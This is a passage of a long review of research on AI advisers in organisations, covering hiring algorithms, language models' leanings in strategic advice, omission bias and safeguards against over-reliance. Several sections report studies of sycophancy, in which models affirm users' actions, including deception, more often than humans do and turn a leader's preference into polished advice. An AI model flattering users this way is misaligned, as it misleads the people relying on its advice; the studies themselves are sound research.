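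Both articles make arguments without presenting new evidence, but the hiring studies give Przegalinska some support. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study were choosing poorly before any algorithm was involved, and the researchers could measure this only by modelling the recruiters' habits. Bommasani and colleagues also found a disparity in the pymetrics data that the overall figures had hidden. Black applicants were recommended nearly as often as white applicants across all applications, but in 10.6% of positions they were selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, by a margin too large to be chance.

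Because the vendor's models always produce the same output from the same data, the researchers could also rerun 939 applicants through 495 of them, which would be impossible with 495 recruiters. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

These checks were possible only because pymetrics gave outsiders access to its data. Where a vendor refuses, Jemielniak's worry is much harder to answer.

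A firm can also change a model faster than it can change the habits of a hundred managers. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on results such as sales instead of the panel's decisions, so that the model does not simply inherit the panel's preferences. This works only where results exist, and a rejected product has no sales to train on. The hiring models show the same limit. The one without the bonus learned from results and still chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. To find out whether an adviser underrates some group, a firm has to accept a few people the adviser would have rejected.

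It is still unclear how much real organisations narrow their choices in this way. The proofs show that lasting mistakes are possible under stated rules, and the simulations show how they could develop. Researchers have observed parts of the loop in firms, such as applicants rejected by several employers at once and models trained on current staff, but the pymetrics data do not cover repeated retraining of any model. Pedreschi and colleagues, writing mainly about online recommendation systems, call for recording at every step what the system recommended, how people responded and how those responses entered the next round of training. An employer could keep such records for its own adviser. If it also had recruiters judge a random share of applications without the adviser, it could see whether the two sets of choices diverge over successive versions of the adviser.

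## How language-model advisers favour fashionable and agreeable answers

A general language model that a firm rents has usually not been trained on the firm's records, so it can't have learned the firm's habits the way a hiring tool trained on the firm's recruiters' choices can. It may still favour certain answers because of its training text and the way its developers adjusted it afterwards.

### Where the leanings come from

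Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If a thousand articles praise a strategy and ten criticise it, the praise has more influence on the model, whether or not the strategy deserves it. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on strategic decisions, takes its title from this sensitivity to how often something appears in the training text.

Models can also copy what people do without understanding why they do it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. In one version they added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That doesn't show that people like Tenits more, since 12 is more than 11, but the models still favoured Tenits. In another test, the models read scientific summaries that described loss aversion (giving losses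 more weight than equal gains) as a bias. They copied the bias, and did so more when the summary described a stronger effect. If management writing works the same way, even an article criticising a fad could make a model more likely to recommend it. However, when people really did prefer one currency, the models followed them less often as doing so became more expensive.

After this first stage, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Suppose that, of two equally accurate answers, people choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. A model adjusted only to win such comparisons would give the agreeable answer every time. Developers limit how far this stage can change a model, and can ask people to reward accuracy, so the real effect should be smaller. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research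 that traces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, to this kind of training.

### Strategic advice

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, choose between opposing business strategies. There were seven choices:

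- exploring new ideas or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- short-term or long-term goals
- competing or collaborating
- radical or gradual change
- differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commodification (selling a standard product at a low price)
- using technology to automate jobs or to augment workers

The researchers varied the wording of the question and the kind of company, from start-up to conglomerate. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations, although IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* mentions tens of thousands of requests.

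On most choices, the models favoured the same option whatever the company. They preferred differentiation to low-cost competition, augmentation to automation, and the long term to the short term. The main exception was exploration, which ChatGPT tended to favour while other models leaned towards exploiting existing strengths. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that when models did not have to choose, they often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product at the lowest cost. Strategy scholars consider such combinations risky because they leave a firm without clear priorities.

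Rewording the question or asking for arguments on both sides often left the preference in place. Adding details about the company had only a modest effect, about 11% according to the marketing newsletter Weekly AI Marketing Brief. This fits Park's doubts about whether better prompts can fix a rented model's unsuitable advice.

The order of options can also affect a model's answer. Huang and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice opinion questions. The models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models turned small accidental differences of this kind into stable preferences, and warns that people who rely on their advice could settle on an option too early. A manager who always lists the current supplier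 first might therefore mistake the effect of list order for a judgement about the supplier.

### Is a stable preference an error?

Nobody knows the right strategy for an invented company, so the study cannot measure how often the models were wrong. Differentiation may suit most firms, and a model that usually recommends it would then usually be right, but it may still be unable to tell which firms are the exceptions.

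Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70 out of 100 firms. One adviser recommends it to all 100 and is right 70 times. A second adviser studies each firm and is right 80% of the time, whether or not differentiation is the better strategy for that firm.

| | Adviser that always recommends differentiation | Adviser that studies each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firms given the right advice | 70 | 80 |
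| Chance that a recommendation to differentiate is right | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that a recommendation to compete on cost is right | never made | 63% |

The first adviser's recommendation gives a board no reason to change its mind, just like a recommendation from an adviser that endorses good and bad policies equally often. Either recommendation from the second adviser would give the board a reason to do so. Both advisers might write equally polished memos that mention the firm by name.

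A better test would change a fact that should reverse the advice, and check whether it does. For example, a company that will run out of cash in three weeks has to deal with the short term first, whatever its long-term plans. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. This preference is stronger evidence of error than the preference for differentiation.

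Forcing a model to choose between two labels may also misrepresent the advice it would give in practice. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models' direct answers about whom to trust were inconsistent with the choices they made after seeing how an algorithm and a human expert had performed. The strategic-advice study covers GPT-5 and other models available by March 2026, all from before the current generation, so newer models may respond more to context.

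### Spreading management fashions

In the 1990s the management scholar Eric Abrahamson described how consultants, business schools and the business press create management fashions by persuading managers that a technique is both rational and new. Language models are trained on what these groups write, and can repeat the same ideas to thousands of firms at very little cost, in a form that seems tailored to each one.

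Advice that would be good for any one firm could still do harm if many firms follow it. If four of five competing manufacturers follow advice to go upmarket, they will crowd the premium end, and the fifth may do better by selling cheaply. Models may also keep recommending a fashion after it has passed, because their training text ends at a certain date. They also seem to promote AI itself, a current fashion, according to *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

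Human consultants follow fashions too, so a model's advice is not necessarily worse than the advice a firm would otherwise buy. Romasanta and colleagues liken the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". They measured the models' recommendations, not what firms then did, so their study does not show that AI has made companies' strategies more alike.

Models may also widen the range of options that managers consider. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, found that students who used a language model proposed more strategic alternatives, though, as the title indicates, with less focus. A model can be useful for listing options even if its choice between them is predictable.

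### Agreement with the user

A model's advice can also depend on what its user seems to want. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human respondents. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were wrong. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60.

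Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a conflict with another person, participants were less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to an AI designed not to be sycophantic. A manager in a dispute with a colleague might respond the same way. But the experiments compared two kinds of AI, so they do not show whether talking to a sycophantic AI is worse than thinking it over alone.

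Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how agreement affects the search for evidence. Their 557 participants did a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12. These numbers fit the guess, but they also fit the true rule in the original puzzle, any three rising numbers, so the test makes the person more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. An AI that supplies only examples matching the user's guess has the same effect. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot hindered discovery about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Participants who received examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often.

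### How a leader's preference returns as advice

TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* describes how an agreeable chatbot can turn a chief executive's first preference into a polished recommendation that looks like objective analysis. This can happen when the executive reveals the preference in the question, for example by asking for help with a plan to close a branch, or chooses facts that support it.

Suppose there are five good reasons to close a branch and five equally good reasons to keep it open. A director who wants to close it gives the AI four reasons for closing it and one for keeping it open. An adviser with no tendency to flatter would still recommend closure, because most of the evidence it received favours closure. Making models less sycophantic would therefore solve only part of the problem.

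The director at least knows what went into the conversation and can discount the answer accordingly. Board members can't do this unless they see the question and documents the director supplied, and any unfavourable answers.

### Does sycophantic advice make people more extreme?

If people took agreement at face value, sycophantic advice should push them further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant faced ten of these decisions and began by stating which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes, and others without AI. In some chats, the researchers had instructed the model to be more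 sycophantic.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their final choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI, and the ordinary version reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though many of these changes could have been due to chance. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

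With the more sycophantic version, which raised supporting points 77% of the time, the narrowing almost disappeared, but the gap was no wider than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and objections it provides. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their starting views than those who used it less, as we would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery.

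This study is the best evidence on whether AI advice makes people more extreme on average, because it covers many kinds of decision and includes a comparison without AI. Both it and the study by Cheng and colleagues found that a more sycophantic AI had worse effects than a less sycophantic one, so their results do not contradict each other. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is involved, as in politics or conflicts between groups.

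The experiment also gave participants less control over the AI than a leader often has. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the decision and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but they did not have to choose what to include from the many facts about a company. They made the final decision themselves, whereas a leader may present the AI's answer to a board that has not seen the conversation.

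Less disagreement isn't always an improvement, because an adviser with a fixed opinion would bring people with opposite views closer together by pulling both towards its own. The gain in accuracy shows that useful information explains at least part of the change. Where the right choice depends on personal values, it is harder to separate the effect of information from that of the model's leanings. The executives who became too optimistic about Nvidia's share price after consulting ChatGPT could have been following the model's leaning, or it could have confirmed their own.

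Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, some as recent as September 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment. Sycophancy had not clearly risen or fallen since 2024. These tests covered only the models' first replies, so they do not show how the newer models would affect people's decisions.

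Some newer models disagree with users in certain cases. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Grok 4.6 said governments should not cancel student debt on a large scale, whether the user leaned for or against cancellation. Claude Sonnet 5 argued against a user who leaned towards exploiting a competitor's confidential information. These are individual examples, but they show that reducing sycophancy does not make an adviser neutral, because a model that resists its user's opinion may push its own.

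### Action and inaction

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when inaction causes as much harm as acting would. Measuring it requires two versions of the same choice. Suppose a firm asks an AI adviser whether to close a branch, and the adviser answers no. If the firm had already scheduled the closure and asked whether to cancel it, a consistent adviser would answer yes. An adviser that answers no to both questions favours inaction regardless of the outcome, while one that answers yes to both favours action.

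*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, then five more, on 218 such pairs of moral dilemmas. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
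| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Most of the 13 models favoured inaction more often than action, but three did the opposite. In each of three model families, the larger model showed less omission bias than the smaller one. The rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which different moral theories conflict. On a random sample from the full set, the first eight models favoured inaction in about 17% of pairs on average, compared with 30% on the selected dilemmas.

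Asking the eight models to reason step by step cut the average rate of inaction from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of action in both versions from 6% to 14%. Asking them to give a first answer and then argue against it raised the average rate of inaction to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may use its later reasoning to justify a hasty first answer.

Other studies differ on whether models favour action or inaction. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models showed a stronger bias towards inaction (omission bias) than people, although it used only 13 pairs of dilemmas. But *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) found that GPT-4o, when tested on advice about students, recommended intervening with 73.5% of them when only 29.9% needed it by the researchers' standard. At a university with 10,000 students, that would be about 4,360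 too many interventions in each round of advice. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that models playing a group game changed their answers much more often than people did, even when keeping the same answer would have helped the group.

The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. In a moral dilemma, acting often means causing harm directly, which gives a model a reason to hold back. A user who asks what to do for a student probably expects a proposal. Results from moral dilemmas are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will recommend reorganising a department.

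Status quo bias, a preference for the existing state of affairs, differs from omission bias. If a branch closure is already scheduled, doing nothing closes the branch, while preserving the status quo means cancelling the closure. There is less evidence on status quo bias in AI advice. Huang and colleagues combined it with three other biases, including anchoring, and found that together they shifted the three models' answers by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on a 100-point scale. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested whether models could imitate biased people, which is different from giving biased advice. The models could reproduce the human preference for the status quo, but this depended heavily on the prompt, and models told to act with biases exaggerated the preference.

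### When the three pulls conflict

A general model's advice may favour fashionable ideas, the user's view or inaction. The table shows how these biases could combine for a manufacturer deciding whether to change its strategy, assuming that differentiation is in fashion, the model favours inaction and no change is under way.

| The firm now | What its leader wants | Pull of fashion | Pull of the user's view | Pull of inaction |
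|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells cheaply | To keep selling cheaply | Change | Keep | Keep |
| Sells cheaply | To go upmarket | Change | Change | Keep |
| Sells a premium brand | To keep the brand | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Sells a premium brand | To compete on price | Keep | Change | Keep |

A language model that favours fashionable answers helps preserve a firm's practice only if the practice is already fashionable. A model that agrees with its user supports what the leader already wants, whether that is keeping the practice or changing it. A model that prefers inaction protects whatever will happen if nobody intervenes, which could be a reorganisation that the previous chief executive set in motion. Some models favour action, which would have the opposite effect. The claim that AI advisers entrench existing practices is therefore much less certain for general language models than for models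 trained on a firm's own decisions.

An employer can test for each tendency by changing one part of the question. It can reverse the leader's stated preference, describe the opposite course as already scheduled, or change a fact about the firm that ought to change the advice. If reversing the preference reverses the recommendation, the adviser is probably following the leader. If the recommendation stays the same when the changed fact should have altered it, the adviser is probably repeating a general preference. Models' answers vary even when the question stays the same, so the employer would need to ask each version several times.

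If the premium manufacturer's leader wants to keep the brand, a model's advice to keep it is weak evidence for that choice, because models tend to favour advice that is fashionable, pleases the user and requires no change. Advice to compete on price would go against all three tendencies, so the board would have more reason to examine the arguments for it.

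## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance

A banner warning that the software is unreliable might make people reject more bad advice, but also more good advice. A fair test of a safeguard must therefore count how much of each people reject.

### Reasons attached to a recommendation

An adviser that gives its reasons seems easier to check, because a reviewer can look for a weak argument. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, which funds start-ups working on social problems and screens thousands of applications a year. The 228 evaluators were 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real submissions to a 2024 health competition, with two and a half minutes for each decision.

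Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations to pass or fail a submission, or the same recommendations with written reasons. A submission had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regarded three as objective, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the idea was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

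| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI passed a submission | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI rejected a submission | 38% | 60% | 65% |

Evaluators without AI never saw its recommendations, so the first column shows how often the two would have agreed anyway.

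Adding reasons to the AI's recommendation made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a submission on a matter of opinion. Without AI, evaluators rejected 24% of these submissions. The recommendation alone raised that share by 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons raised it by 32. When the AI rejected a submission on objective grounds, the increases were 23 points without reasons and 20 with them, which did not differ significantly. Experts were about as susceptible as the students.

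Suppose the AI rejects 100 good ideas on subjective grounds, and evaluators treat these rejections like any others. They would turn down about 24 of the ideas without AI, 44 if they saw the AI's recommendation, and 56 if they also saw its reasons.

Later analyses suggest that wrong rejections did increase. An abstract for a November 2026 talk, published by the innovation research group TECHNIS, compares the evaluators' decisions with an independent expert benchmark. The AI's recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Evaluators disproportionately followed the AI's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of ideas that should have passed. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects flawed advice.

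The size of the loss is less certain. In the first version of the study, outside judges rated how innovative each submission was. Without AI, the submissions that evaluators passed scored 0.15 points higher than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points with recommendations alone and 0.31 with reasons added. By that measure, evaluators given reasons still chose better than those without AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also found that both kinds of AI help were better than none. In all versions, adding reasons brought no overall improvement over recommendations alone. All of them rely on experts' opinions, since nobody yet knows which start-ups will succeed.

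Another problem with reasons is that a reviewer who finds a bad one can't conclude that the recommendation is wrong. MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that in 53% of the cases where the tool and the staff both rejected a submission, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated grounds was wrong.

### Why explanations have different effects

Employees at a large fashion company followed an algorithm less when they could understand it. Timothy DeStefano, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two algorithms of similar quality that recommended how many products to send to each shop. Employees could understand how one worked but not the other. When demand was uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations and made better decisions with it. Interviews suggested that employees were overconfident about finding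 faults in the algorithm they understood. They trusted the opaque one partly because colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

The two field experiments tested different kinds of explanation. The fashion company's employees could see rules they thought they could improve. The evaluators at MIT Solve read fluent paragraphs that, as Lane and colleagues stress, did not reveal how GPT-4 had reached its recommendation. Visible rules give people something to correct, while fluent paragraphs may make them feel that someone has already done the checking.

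An explanation can also have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Support Systems*) reports a study in which 200 people judged prices with help from an AI. Some of them also saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. These explanations directly reduced switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who thought so made more harmful switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to a right one. They measured trust and perceived responsibility rather than assigning them at random, so it is less certain that these attitudes caused the switches.

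Whether people use an explanation also depends on how much work it saves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the reading task without them, and people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, who studies over-reliance, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

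In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit on verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose questions that the AI answered correctly 60% of the time and assigned 20 people to each kind of help.

| What people saw | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
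|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its good advice and corrected more of its bad advice. They were also the only group to score above the AI's 60%. The explanations may have helped because readers could check each step of a verbal argument against the question on the screen. But this group still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

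Explanations no longer helped when Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. They were no more accurate than people who saw the answer alone. In a smaller study of 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on these puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

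Making AI explanations more persuasive does not seem to reduce over-reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations, however persuasive, made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions without substantially changing people's accuracy. Explanations can also make people suspicious of the AI without helping them judge when it is wrong. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

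Expertise helps when experts have facts to check the advice against. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians were more likely than non-experts to catch wrong AI advice on skin cancer. MIT Solve's experts had no comparable advantage, perhaps because no fact could settle whether an idea deserved further consideration. These results don't count against explaining a decision for other purposes, such as letting a rejected applicant challenge it. The law sometimes requires such explanations.

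### Judging first and being made to reflect

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the advice has an independent view to compare with it. Fogliato and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested this safeguard with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Giving a provisional answer did not lengthen the task, which counts against the usual objection that this safeguard takes extra time.

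Cohen and colleagues' smaller puzzle study suggests why people may reject good advice when they answer before seeing it. Each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers, and they kept many of their own wrong answers. Because everyone in the study answered first, it cannot show how much answering first contributed to the problem.

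Making an initial judgement does not reliably protect people from a persuasive adviser. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Even when participants had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

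An employer can measure reliance as experimenters do, by recording people's judgements before they see the AI's advice and comparing them with their final decisions. But someone then has to assess every case unaided, so the employer loses much of the time that the adviser could save.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to force people to think about an AI's advice: making them commit to their own answer first, making them wait for the advice, and making them click to request it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants most disliked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, so the staff who most need the safeguard might gain the least from it.

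When workers in Beck and colleagues' study had to correct any figure they rejected, accepting became the easier option and they rejected fewer. An employer that wants people to think more about advice should require them to do so before accepting it as well as before rejecting it. A reminder alone may not be enough, since adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's flight task.

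People can also reflect on their own biases before they start a task. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, before they screened CVs. Taking the test first led to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The test changed whom people chose, but this does not show that they became better at recognising biased advice.

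### Showing how sure the adviser is

A reviewer has more reason to check an AI's recommendation when the AI reports a 55% chance of being right than when it reports 99%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed that such confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because they had too little knowledge that the AI lacked.

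Showing people the AI's probabilities had mixed results in Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers and had the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but neither figure was clearly better than in the other groups with AI help. On the logic questions, they corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, but followed 7.5 points fewer of its correct ones. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, their accuracy was slightly lower.

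Probabilities are easy to display, but they help only if they are accurate. When an adviser reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times out of ten. Lane and colleagues warn that the percentages GPT-4 gave for each submission were not true probabilities. An employer would have to compare an adviser's stated confidence with its results before showing it to staff.

### Practice with known errors

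Employers can let staff see the adviser fail before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced rare failures during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. More checking should help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when they have good evidence to check it against, as they did in the simulation.

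Seeing errors early did not clearly help the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and general training on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. Neither experiment taught people where a particular system tended to fail, which may be the most useful thing to learn. For example, if most of the documents an adviser misreads are foreign, practice on those documents would show staff where to look for errors.

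Practice with examples of AI errors takes staff time, and someone has to find realistic errors and update them whenever the software changes. Training that contains far more errors than real work does could also teach staff to reject good advice.

### Making people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka and colleagues tested this in a 2000 follow-up to their flight experiment. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students held accountable for other parts of the task or for nothing.

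What employers hold people accountable for therefore matters. In Almog's experiment, reviewing how often people switched to the AI's answer made them less accurate. If an employer audits only failed overrides, accepting the AI's advice becomes the safer choice for staff. Accountability can do little for staff such as the German loan consultants, who had to defend decisions they could not change.

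Asking for written reasons is a weak test of whether someone thought independently. The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment followed the agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so the participants were not necessarily wrong, but a manager reading their reasons could easily assume they had come up with the arguments themselves.

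### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

An adviser can also stay silent when its advice would probably do harm. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Gali Noti and Yiling Chen (2022) designed a system that advises people only when the advice seems likely to improve their decisions. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they always received advice.

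Suppose an AI adviser is right on 98% of 700 routine loan applications and about 71% of 300 unusual ones, or 900 out of 1,000 overall. A loan officer is right on 80% of both kinds when working alone, but accepts any advice that appears. If the adviser comments on every application, the officer makes 900 correct decisions. If the adviser identifies the unusual applications and comments only on the routine ones, the officer makes 926 correct decisions, but is no better at recognising bad advice.

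Cohen and colleagues applied a related rule to their puzzle data. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than its second choice, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the researchers calculated the figure afterwards and did not test the rule on new participants. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a more general model that identifies when AI help is likely to make people more accurate and when it is likely to make them less accurate.

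Selective advice works only if the employer knows where the adviser outperforms its staff, which is difficult to establish when the employer never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. A loan officer who sees no advice on an application might also assume that the software found nothing wrong with it, and could then miss a problem, which is known as an omission error. The screen should therefore make clear that the software has not assessed the case.

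### Advisers that challenge their users

The safeguards described so far leave the adviser's answer as it is, but a language-model adviser could also question the request. In *AI for decision advice*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes this for important decisions. The adviser would point out how much is at stake and ask whether the user is approaching the decision in the right way. It might suggest involving more people, gathering more information or considering other options.

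The proposal came from an informal comparison. Its author imagined situations in which people might ask for important advice, wrote the answers an AI should give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often began a detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they had too little information to help.

A director who asks for help with closing a branch might face questions about what the branch earns, who opposes the closure and what alternatives the company has considered. The answers could reveal reasons for keeping it open that the director had left out. A director who wants only support could still give selective answers or use a more agreeable chatbot. Forethought also recognises that an adviser raising ethical considerations could become annoying or push an agenda.

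The comparison shows that the models' answers differed from those the author wanted, but not that people would make better decisions with the author's proposed version. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to an ordinary adviser or a challenging one, for decisions whose quality can be judged.

The adviser could also present the best case for each side. There is some evidence for a version of this. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had a language model argue against another AI's recommendation during group discussions. They found this could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, usually without making the task feel much more demanding. Lane and colleagues suggest that AI should offer several perspectives on matters of opinion, but did not test this.

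Presenting both sides in equally polished arguments could make a choice look balanced when the evidence strongly favours one option, such as closing a branch. The model may also still favour the option it preferred before, as often happened when Romasanta and colleagues asked models for arguments on both sides of a strategic choice.

### Better discrimination or just less trust?

Reducing trust in a good adviser can cause more errors than it prevents. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications, the adviser was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. If a safeguard lowered the officer's acceptance of both good and bad advice in those cases by 10 percentage points, it would prevent eight errors and cause 18. To prevent as many errors as it caused, it would have to lower acceptance of bad advice by 2.25 times as many percentage points as acceptance of good advice.

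People's ability to tell good advice from bad improved most clearly when the language model explained logic questions. The explanations helped them both to accept good advice and to correct bad advice. This result comes from small groups and probably depends on how easily people can check the argument. Selective advice can instead improve decisions by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong, which leaves people fewer bad recommendations to recognise.

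Three safeguards mainly lowered trust in the AI. Recording a judgement first made the veterinary radiologists less willing to agree with the AI in general. Explanations that highlighted gender led people to override the AI more often, but not more accurately. Showing probabilities on the logic questions reduced acceptance of good and bad answers equally. Written reasons at MIT Solve instead made people follow the AI's rejections more often, without improving their choices.

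Forced reflection, practice with errors and accountability for accuracy are harder to classify. They reduced reliance on wrong advice or increased checking, which could help people tell good advice from bad, but those results alone do not show how much good advice people also rejected. An employer could find out by giving staff cases with known answers, with and without the safeguard, and counting how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

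## Which decisions suit AI advice

An organisation with an AI adviser can let a person decide every case alone, let the AI decide every case alone, or have a person decide every case after seeing the AI's advice. It can also divide the cases, so that the AI decides some without review and a person decides the others.

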